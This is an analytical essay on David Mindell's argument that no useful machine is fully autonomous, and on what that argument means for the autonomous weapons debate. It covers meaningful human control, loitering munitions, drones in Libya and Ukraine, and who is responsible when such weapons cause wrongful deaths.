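# David Mindell's argument about machine autonomy and the debate over autonomous weapons

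## What Mindell claims about autonomy, and what he has said about weapons

David Mindell is an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's page *David A. Mindell* lists more than 25 oceanographic expeditions, 34 patents, and Humatics, a navigation company he co-founded. He argues that no useful machine is fully autonomous, because people always direct, surround and supply it. He makes this argument most fully in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), a book about undersea vehicles, airliners, spacecraft and military drones.

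The argument bears on a dispute over autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, also called a lethal autonomous weapon system, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and some governments and campaigners want a ban. Many of them demand "meaningful human control", meaning that people should keep a substantive, informed part in each use of force. Many also fear an "accountability gap", in which a weapon does wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

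People in this debate usually describe the human's role as being in, on or out of the loop. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. With a person *on* the loop, it attacks unless that person stops it. With people *out of* the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack.

If Mindell is right that every machine has people around it, it is less clear what a ban on autonomous weapons would forbid, or how there could ever be no one responsible for what such a weapon does. But he makes this claim in more than one form, and it may be true in a form that makes no difference to weapons.

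### Three myths

Mindell came to the argument through engineering. In the late 1980s he joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, which built remote robots for exploring the sea floor. In a talk at Google in October 2015, he recalled that everyone at the lab believed the field was moving from crewed submarines to remote vehicles and then to autonomous ones, but it didn't develop that way. Woods Hole's newest craft are hybrids that someone steers only some of the time, and the old crewed submarine Alvin now runs software first written for autonomous vehicles.

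Mindell found the same pattern in the Apollo programme, the subject of an earlier book. The engineers of the lunar computer first imagined an interface with two buttons, one for going to the moon and one for coming home, but the astronauts got a rich set of instruments and controls. Just before landing, Neil Armstrong moved the computer from a highly automatic mode to a less automatic one, in which his commands still went through software to the engines. He did not switch it off, as the popular story claims. Soviet spacecraft of the time were more automatic and left their crews much less to do, even though their analog computers were simpler.

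Mindell draws three "myths" of robotics from cases like these. The myth of linear progress is the belief that technology evolves from direct human involvement to remote operation and then to full autonomy. His example is the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and "the technology itself" were both "rapidly moving toward pushing humans out of the loop". Mindell replies that there is no evidence of this natural evolution, and that people are if anything getting more closely involved with their machines. This is a good answer to Singer's claim about technology, but it doesn't address his claim about policymakers, which is surely more important for weapons. A government can decide to take people out of the loop whether or not technology has a natural direction.

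The myth of replacement is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. People first imagined railways as substitutes for horses, a role trains filled very poorly, and railways succeeded when people found new uses for them. Automation likewise tends to change a task, and often adds to the work or shifts it to someone else. On Mindell's account, remotely piloted aircraft fly new kinds of mission rather than the same missions as crewed aircraft.

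The myth most relevant here is full autonomy, the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell grants that machines act without help for periods of time, but he argues that a machine wholly independent of human direction would be "a useless machine". He writes that only a rock is truly autonomous, and that even a rock's shape and place come from its surroundings. For anything that looks autonomous, he argues, "we can always find the wrapper of human control that makes it useful".

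The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows what he means by a wrapper. Three untethered robots called Remus 6000 scanned the sea floor two miles down. Two searched while the third spent three hours on the ship, where engineers copied its data, charged its batteries and loaded a new search plan. Twelve engineers worked in shifts to read the sonar images, which required judgment a computer could not easily supply. After five days they saw what looked like debris, reprogrammed the vehicles to go back with cameras, and found the wreck.

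There were people all around these robots, but nobody was steering while a robot was down there. A wrapper in Mindell's sense is compatible with long stretches in which the machine senses and acts alone, and he never claims otherwise. His working definition of autonomy is "a human-designed means" for turning data from the environment into purposeful plans and actions. A weapon that detects a vehicle, classifies it as a tank and dives on it fits that definition. Mindell rejects *full* autonomy, which the definition of an autonomous weapon does not require.

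His preferred alternative is "situated autonomy": automatic action within bounds that a human setting provides.

### The perfect five and the four questions

Mindell also explains his view using a scale of automation from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, which runs from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the machine does. Many engineers treat 10 as the goal. Mindell prefers what he calls the "perfect five", where the person is in control, the automation is transparent enough to trust, and the user can turn functions on and off as the situation changes. He thinks this is harder to build than a 10. In his Google talk, he said that engineers had worked out how to make an aircraft take off, fly and land by itself twenty years earlier, but were only beginning to think about how to do the same from an airport that other people are using.

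To support this, he quotes *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the Pentagon by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers. His quotation is almost word for word. The Board wrote that "there exist no fully autonomous systems", and that the same is true of soldiers and other service members. In the talk, Mindell combined this with a line from the next page, that all autonomous systems are "joint human-machine cognitive systems".

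The context is less helpful to Mindell, because the Board wanted the military to use more autonomy. It complained that the Pentagon was underusing proven technology, partly because the word "autonomy" made commanders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, and the sentence he quotes was part of its effort to calm that fear. The comparison with soldiers can also be used against his argument. A soldier has orders, training and a chain of command, and so is not fully autonomous, but still picks out a person and shoots. An autonomous weapon with no more independence than a soldier could still do everything its critics object to.

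On the same pages the Board advised the Pentagon to drop "levels of autonomy" because a mission consists of many functions running at once, and designers can assign each one separately to the person or the computer. This objection only partly applies to Mindell's five, since he wants systems that move up and down the scale. But a single number still describes a weapon poorly, because an average of its functions would hide the one that people are arguing about. A drone could navigate, avoid collisions and land without help while a person approves every shot. Another could need a pilot for the whole flight and then choose its own target.

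Instead of asking whether a system is manned or unmanned, Mindell asks where the people are, which people they are, what they do, and when they do it. The pilot of an armed drone may do much the same work as one in a cockpit, but thousands of miles from the results, at no bodily risk, and perhaps with different training and standing. The question of when people act is the least familiar. Mindell suggests that when a spacecraft lands "automatically", we can think of it as controlled by programmers who wrote its instructions months or years before. Operating such a system can be "like cooperating with a ghost". He adds that describing the programmers as in control may stretch our notion of control.

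The usual definition of an autonomous weapon answers Mindell's question "when?" by specifying that people act before the weapon picks its target and need not act afterwards. The category is therefore compatible with his questions, despite his talk of myths. Asking them makes it possible to define the category more exactly and to distinguish cases that share the label, such as a missile that someone fires at a ship already in view and a drone that searches for targets for hours over ground its operator has never seen.

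### The evidence from Predator

Mindell's main military example is the Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. The figures here come from *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, a published extract from his book. A single combat air patrol, which keeps one place under watch around the clock, used four aircraft and needed more than 150 people, or nearly forty per aircraft. In 2009 Predator accounted for nearly 4 percent of all air force personnel and more than 9 percent of its pilots. The air force had bought enough aircraft for more than sixty patrols. In 2012 it put more operators of remotely piloted aircraft through initial training than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

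Predator crews did not experience their work as automated war. They might watch one farmhouse for hours before an attack. "I'm taking real lives," one operator said in reply to critics of "video-game" warfare. Speaking at Google, Mindell said that Predator crews suffered post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as air force pilots in cockpits. The Predator had also moved toward more human involvement, as his theory predicts. In *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), an MIT interview reposted on the website Robohub, he said that its designers had first envisioned an aircraft able to fly without any human help.

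This is a fair rebuke to anyone who thinks "unmanned" means "without people". But it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons because, as Mindell himself says, Predator is not autonomous. It is remotely piloted, with a person in the loop for every shot. Studying it can show how much human work a remote weapon takes, but not what a weapon that selects its own targets would be like or how many people it would still involve.

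The headcount that Mindell offers as proof of human involvement also covers everyone a patrol needs, without separating out the few who decide to fire. And 150 people per patrol is expensive. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked at the same kind of staffing and saw a reason to reduce it. The board called the operating costs of some systems unsustainable and hoped that more autonomy would let one person run several aircraft.

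### The exchange at Google

Mindell's longest statement about autonomous weapons seems to be his answer to an audience question at Google. He had just described a project for the US Navy's research office, a full-size cargo helicopter that could find its own landing zone. The Marines who would receive the supplies had told the engineers they were terrified by the idea of a ten-ton machine bearing down on them with nobody aboard. So the team gave the person on the ground a few simple commands: go away, abort, circle, choose another zone. Someone with fifteen minutes' training had to be able to use them.

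A listener pointed out that it would then be a small step to add an infrared camera and a minigun and fire at anything warm. He or she asked whether anything could stop an evil genius or some small branch of the CIA from building such a machine once engineers had solved the other problems.

Mindell first summarized US policy as "we don't do that" and said that weapons "are always released under some kind of human approval process". He guessed that the policy would, if anything, grow stronger, because officers were worried about what remained of their profession. If flying the aircraft was no longer their great skill, he said, then deciding whom to kill, and when, was important for them to keep.

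He then said that a guided missile from the 1950s is already a case of situated autonomy, since a person aims and releases it and some automatic function does the rest. Landmines, he said, are also autonomous weapons, "without a lot of discrimination", and many people think they cross an ethical line. He said the debates are about where to draw that line. He ended with his personal view that you are a lot more likely to be killed by a poorly designed robot than by an evil one.

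Mindell was improvising, and it would be unfair to read his reply as a treatise. But he overstated US policy even then, since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. He also left most of the question unanswered, because the listener had asked about people whom US policy would not stop. His guess that officers would defend their role is interesting, but it is about professional pride, and he gave no technical reason why the human must stay.

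The landmine example is the most useful part of Mindell's answer, because in it he explicitly accepts that autonomous weapons exist and that one kind may be unacceptable. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. When Mindell calls full autonomy a myth, he does not mean that there is nothing to regulate.

His closing remark about evil robots does not address most critics' concerns. Someone can worry about an accountability gap without imagining a malevolent machine. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, for example, is a poorly designed robot. The Defense Science Board had already linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire.

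Mindell has said little more about weapons since. In the 2017 interview he said that future military robots would probably keep some link to human commanders and analysts, and that researchers should work on making those links robust instead of ignoring them. Two years later, in an interview with MIT News, he criticised engineers who imagine autonomy as being "alone in the world", independent of all infrastructure. He thought this clearly wrong on public roads but said, without elaborating, that it was "potentially appropriate for military operations". A weapon that is independent of infrastructure can still serve human purposes, but nobody can approve or stop its shots if it has no communications link, so the remark is in tension with his 2017 advice.

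He appears to have said nothing more about weapons in public between then and December 2026, though the field has changed. In May 2026, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the president of Anduril in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, introducing the company as a builder of "a slate of autonomous weapons" and defence systems for the American military. That label alone doesn't establish whether a person approves each attack, but it does make "we don't do that" sound dated.

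### Three readings of the claim

Mindell's thesis, which he tends to state as a single claim, contains at least three claims with very different consequences for weapons. He does not separate them himself, so the division that follows is this report's analysis.

On a *conceptual* reading, the claim is that a machine with no human direction at all would be useless, so any useful machine has some. The remarks about rocks and wrappers fit this reading, as does his statement that full autonomy, in the sense of a machine that needs no human input, "will always be out of reach". The claim is very hard to deny, because designing, programming and launching a machine all count as direction. For the same reason, it implies almost nothing about weapons. Even a landmine has human direction in this sense, because someone designed it and someone buried it for a purpose, yet it kills whoever steps on it.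 Every autonomous weapon that anyone has proposed, including the worst of them, would also have a wrapper in this sense.

On an *empirical* reading, the claim is about what happens when robots leave the laboratory. Where lives and real resources are at stake, Mindell writes, "we tend to add more human approvals and interventions". This seems to be the claim he cares about most. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he told MIT News in *Robots and us* (2015), saying he had forty years of examples. When a listener at Google asked whether the perfect five would still apply in 20 years, he replied that his argument was empirical and that he could be wrong by then.

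There are reasons to doubt that weapons resemble Mindell's examples. His vehicles are mostly expensive machines that their owners want back. James Kinsey, a Woods Hole engineer who gave up on a more autonomous design, told him that "people like to know where their stuff is". By contrast, a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target, destroys itself in the attack. The people at risk in his stories are also usually passengers, crews or friendly troops, who can demand a say in the design as the Marines did, while the people a weapon might hit cannot.

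Communications may matter most. Undersea robots became less autonomous partly because links to the surface improved, and even a little contact with people made them more effective. In war, the enemy tries to cut those links. The Defense Science Board listed jamming among the dangers to unmanned systems, and noted that most experience so far came from skies that the United States controlled. Predator flew in those conditions. If good communications keep people involved, an enemy who can jam them gives designers a strong reason to make the machines more autonomous.

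On a third reading, the claim is *design advice*: engineers should keep people closely involved, because the systems work better. Mindell said at Google that building a car without a red stop button means assuming that other people, elsewhere and earlier, understood everything there is to know about the drive. He thinks we know this is false, because the person on the spot sees things that the programmers could not. His argument carries over to weapons rather well, since the assumption looks even weaker when the task is telling a fighter from a farmer.

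He does not treat this as decisive in every case. When another listener asked whether a computer should ever overrule its user, he answered that this only moves the judgment from the person on the scene to a group around a table six months earlier. The group has the advantage of being rested and having time to deliberate. He called the choice of which to trust "just a judgment call" and asked only that everyone be able to see who is making it and why. A careful military can use advice of this kind to build a better weapon, but there is no reason in it to expect that a careless one will listen. The advice should also be less necessary the more natural the drift toward human involvement really is.

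## Whether people around a weapon amount to meaningful human control

Article 36, a British NGO, put meaningful human control at the centre of the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 it began publishing papers arguing that international law should require such control over every individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain why governments were more receptive to this idea than to a ban. Anyone can understand the phrase, and it is vague enough that states can support it while disagreeing about a lot. Diplomats also don't have to decide where automation ends and autonomy begins, because they can ask what people ought to do with any weapon.

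Mindell similarly asks what a system's people do rather than whether it is manned. But he asks this to describe the system, while Article 36 wants to set a minimum for human control.

The clearest statement of that minimum is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva by Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. It starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising substantive control.

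If Mindell is right that every useful machine has human direction, no weapon could violate the first premise. But the second premise concerns the quality of a person's involvement, not just their presence. Pointing out the people around a weapon therefore doesn't satisfy the demand for meaningful human control.

Roff and Moyes list what makes control stronger. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the place where it will operate. Someone must act while that information is current and have a real chance to intervene, and someone must answer for the outcome. These conditions have to be met for each attack, at the tactical level, so a general's approval of the wider operation is not enough.

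*What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that the law of war already obliges attackers to gather information about a target and its surroundings, so demanding this again adds nothing. Roff and Moyes reasonably reply that the law attaches such duties to an "attack", and nobody has settled how large or how long an attack can be. A military that calls a whole day's search one attack could technically comply with the law while its commanders know less and less about what they are hitting.

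### The people around a Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a good test of whether having people around a weapon amounts to meaningful human control. A crew launches it from a ground vehicle behind the battle zone, and it circles over an assigned area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that a newer version can search for up to nine hours without needing an operator to intervene.

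*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) reports that the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this account in 2015. The company wrote that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that no current system had the loitering mode. However, its promotional material described Harpies that loiter for many hours and attack radars autonomously. The discussion below concerns the weapon as advertised.

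Armies divide the work differently, but for a Harpy the answers to Mindell's four questions would look roughly like this:

| Who | When and where they act | What they know | Last chance to affect the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Years earlier, at the factory | Which radar signals the weapon should recognise | The final version of the software |
| Planners | Hours or days earlier, at headquarters | Intelligence about air defences and civilians in the area | The choice of search area |
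| Commander | Shortly before launch | The plan and the latest reports | The order to launch |
| Launch crew | At launch, behind the battle zone | The search area and the state of the weapon | The launch itself |

This is a real and fairly thick wrapper of human control, but every entry in the last column comes before the weapon has found anything. If a radar switches on in the seventh hour, nobody judges whether to attack that radar in that place at that moment. Saxon also argues that the last human decision is to launch, and that this isn't a judgment about a target.

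Whether that is acceptable depends on details the wrapper doesn't specify. Suppose a ship's crew has just located a radar on an uninhabited island and sends a Harpy to search within a mile of it for ten minutes. The software still completes the selection, but the commander knows what is there, and that will very probably not have changed when the weapon dives. I think most people would call this control if the weapon weren't labeled autonomous.

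Extending a weapon's search to nine hours over a port city would make its behaviour harder for a commander to predict. Roff and Moyes observe that this difficulty grows with the size of the area, the length of time and the complexity of the setting. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's example, the enemy can drive a mobile radar from empty ground to a spot near a school or hospital while the weapon is in the air.

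The type of target matters as much. In an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child in the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. People, unlike radars, can also surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. A ten-minute search for soldiers may therefore require more judgment than a much longer search for radars. All these cases involve designers, planners, a commander and a crew, so the presence of those people cannot separate the good ones from the bad.

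### Libya and Ukraine

Two wars since Mindell's book came out bear on his empirical claim that people add approvals when lives are at stake.

In Libya in 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli used Turkish equipment to pursue a retreating enemy. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives on its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* adds that the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, was designed to attack people.

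The panel never states that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating alone, though many headlines took its report to describe the first time a robot had hunted and killed people by itself. The same offensive involved howitzers and rockets, and the panel's "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and Kallenborn notes that it looks exactly the same in either mode. Even taking a captured one apart might not settle what it can do, according to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. So Libya is weak evidence for or against Mindell's argument.

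The evidence from Ukraine is better, but it covers two quite different arrangements. In the more common one, a pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and the software locks on to the target's image. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes how the drone can then home in even if jamming cuts the link. Trench Art, a publication covering the war, dates the large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. This arrangement is close to Mindell's guided missile, because a person has judged the particular target, usually moments before the attack. If jamming cuts the link, that person can no longer call off the attack.

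In the other arrangement, the software chooses the target. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Shpodareva, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a test about two years earlier. He said that after launch the drones found and struck their targets with no operator involved, apparently killing people.

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of *New York Times* reporting. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found an Nvidia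 computer module and unencrypted object-recognition code.

The investigators belong to one side of the war, and we can't learn much from a crash into a wall about how well the software picks targets. Still, readable code is much better evidence than anyone has from Libya. Mindell would reject the label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). He would have a point, because people wrote that code, obtained a computer that Nvidia does not sell in Russia, and launched the drone towards a city. But if the investigators are right, this is exactly the kind of weapon that Article 36 was worried about.

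Drones in Ukraine have gone from remote control to automatic final approach, and in a few cases to automatic target selection. The main cause seems to be jamming rather than any natural tendency of the technology, so the change is weaker evidence against Mindell's rejection of linear progress than it first appears. The result so far is also mostly a hybrid, rather like the newest craft at Woods Hole. One Ukrainian programmer, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls it "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, navigation help and terminal guidance.

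In another case, a military sought more human control over a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an early version of Brimstone, a British missile, could only search for targets by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force urgently sought a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. This is what Mindell would predict. However, the Taliban could not jam aircraft the way Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones.

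Mindell seems right that machines do not inherently progress towards full autonomy. But the war in Ukraine supports the suspicion that the trend he describes towards closer human involvement depends on good communications. And in Ukrainian drones that combine human and machine control, people hand over the last part of the flight, when the killing happens.

### Other ways to locate control

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for a person at the moment of attack. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, argues this using the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the compound as a target. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the target, a computer suggests when to drop the GPS-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence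 or analyses the law.

It looks doubtful that this routine mission, with a human in the cockpit, meets the standard of Roff and Moyes's second premise. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people in the targeting process, and that we should ask whether the military as an organisation controls its critical decisions. This is probably the view in the weapons debate closest to Mindell's.

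The idea that control can be spread among several people works for the F-16 because someone judged that particular compound. The Harpy's people judged only an area and a class of object, so spreading control among them doesn't change the fact that nobody judged the particular target. Amoroso and Tamburrini object similarly to the Dutch government's position that control at the planning stage could be enough. They accept it to some extent for fixed targets known in advance, but not for targets that turn up later, especially near civilians.

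Their own answer is to grade control by weapon and use. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human part after planning or activation.

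Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be enough where planners have already chosen the target and someone only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 4 would be for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects such as incoming shells. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the operator really chooses the target, as when someone fires a salvo at one specific line of tanks, and the Harpy would not meet that condition.

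This scale looks like the best of the proposals because it tracks the factors that changed the verdict on the Harpy. It also avoids the problem with Sheridan's ten-point scale by grading only target selection and attack, not the whole machine. Its weakness is that the difference between levels 3 and 5 may be a software setting. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check afterwards.

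Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that a person at the trigger is such a strong safeguard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) recalls that in 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. People were involved at every stage, and one investigation counted 130 human errors.

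Cummings would replace meaningful human control with two layers of certification. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions, and rigorous testing would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would. She did not think many weapons would pass. She wrote that computer vision based on machine learning fell well short of this standard, and that engineers did not know how to test it for unforeseen conditions.

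Certification is a good way to measure how often a weapon errs. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people on average can still make disastrous ones that a person would have caught, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. One can therefore accept Cummings's test as a requirement and still want a person to check the weapon's targets.

The newest proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), goes furthest towards delegation. It proposes that commanders treat machines somewhat as they treat junior officers, stating an aim and limits but leaving the method open. In its fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and its commander has ordered it to report any change of route that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the radio fails,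 and the vehicle goes ahead anyway. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has completed part of it.

Letting a robot ambulance take a detour before a human approves it is sensible, since late approval does little harm, and it resembles Mindell's situated autonomy. The same arrangement is alarming for a weapon, because approval after a strike cannot protect the people it hit. The ambulance example therefore leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

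### What happens to the person who stays

All the stricter proposals rely on a person who can think independently of the machine. Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that AI targeting systems erode this ability. Her examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster. The human chooses from the software's list of "objects of interest", so the software determines what the human considers, and speed favours automatic thinking over deliberation. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people trust computer recommendations too readily and overlook evidence against them, particularly under time pressure.

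The operator may also not know what the recommendation is based on. Schwarz retells the story of a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones, because of how the researchers had taken their photographs.

This is a serious problem for Mindell's "perfect five", which depends on automation that its user can understand and overrule. Mindell asks what people do, and here they approve targets, but Schwarz argues that the decision may hardly be their own. Her evidence shows that this tends to happen, but not that independent judgment is impossible. It suggests giving people more time and other sources of information rather than removing them.

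Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful". Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote the targeting code years before. On the second reading, every weapon would meet the demand, because each has the human wrapper that Mindell describes. Holland Michel also finds the word too passive, since a military could install a kill switch that nobody intends to use. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, which is hardly more precise.

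Holland Michel would prefer "mindful" control, by someone attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases. For example, an interface could refuse an attack until the user had checked other sources for civilians near the target. This is a practical answer to Schwarz, at least when there is time for such checks. Mindful control helps less with weapons that search for targets on their own, because a crew could launch a Harpy attentively and still know nothing about the radar it hits eight hours later.

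## Who is responsible when control is spread over many people

If the people who launched a weapon could not have known what it would hit, it is hard to say who should answer for the deaths it causes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for those deaths, and that armies should therefore not use it. Much of the later writing on the accountability gap is an attempt to rebut his paper.

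### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone who can bear moral and legal responsibility for every death, especially every civilian death. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement also has a practical basis, because rules against attacking civilians achieve little unless identifiable people have to obey them and can face trial for breaking them. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically do so.

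Sparrow's test case is an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has given a confused order. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the machine does it.

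The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

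Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow agrees that commanders are responsible for artillery, because an officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will miss. He thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choice but don't determine it.

The remaining candidate is the machine, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires real suffering, of a kind that would make us feel remorse if we had punished the wrong robot. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

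Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them. An army could still punish the commander, but Sparrow says that would be unfair, and that punishing nobody would be unfair to the dead.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical question. He is worried about machines that have something like their own beliefs and values and revise them as they learn. The Harpy and most of the drones in Ukraine probably fall outside his argument.

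### Finding people and blaming them

Mindell's claim bears on the premise that a weapon's autonomy cuts its makers and users off from what it does. If human intentions enter every machine through design, programming and deployment, then there are people to examine after any wrongful attack. Mindell doesn't seem to have drawn this conclusion about weapons himself, but Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, comes very close to it in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, and that when one of them kills, "a human has decided to kill".

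Sparrow could accept much of this. He writes that if we hold someone else responsible for an agent's act, we must deny that the agent acted autonomously. He also suggests that his argument is a reason to think fully autonomous machines are further off than enthusiasts claim. So if Mindell is right, Sparrow's test case may never arise, and commanders will remain responsible in the way artillery officers are.

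However, a version of the gap can arise even when the machine has no mind of its own. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, separates causal responsibility, which even a volcano can have, from moral responsibility, which only people can have. Everyone in the wrapper of human control helps to cause the attack, but whether any of them is to blame depends on what they knew, intended and could have prevented.

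Heller explains that a war crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. An honest mistake rules out all three, even when it was grossly negligent.

Having more people involved can make a conviction easier. In one of Heller's examples, an autonomous weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This example supports Mindell best, because examining the network of people behind the weapon identifies someone who is guilty.

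But an organisation can also divide knowledge so that nobody has enough to foresee the harm. Suppose a tester knows that a weapon's software confuses police and enemy uniforms in poor light, but not where the army will use it. A planner knows that police patrol the area at dusk, but has never seen the test results. Neither could foresee that the weapon would kill police officers, and neither has committed a war crime. They may deserve some blame for not asking or not passing on what they knew, but that is a much weaker charge.

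### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly Black Hawk helicopters. Cummings cites the case as a human failure, and it also shows how responsibility can become hard to assign even when no autonomous weapon is involved. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries radar and air traffic controllers, was supposed to be guiding the pilots.

The figure of 130 human errors sounds like a rough total across several official inquiries, though Cummings presents it as the finding of one. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, attributes it to an Air Force official familiar with the investigations, who spoke of more than 130 mistakes.

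In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the investigations. It reports that the Air Force's accident board blamed "a chain of events". Commanders gave unclear guidance, and their units misunderstood their responsibilities. Nobody had properly integrated the Army's helicopter flights with Air Force operations. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the fighter pilots. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters after a look that he said lasted three or four seconds, and his wingman, who couldn't identify them, never told him so.

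The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried one of them, the senior director of the AWACS crew, and acquitted him. Another officer received a formal reprimand as nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three received nothing. Sixteen months after the deaths, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

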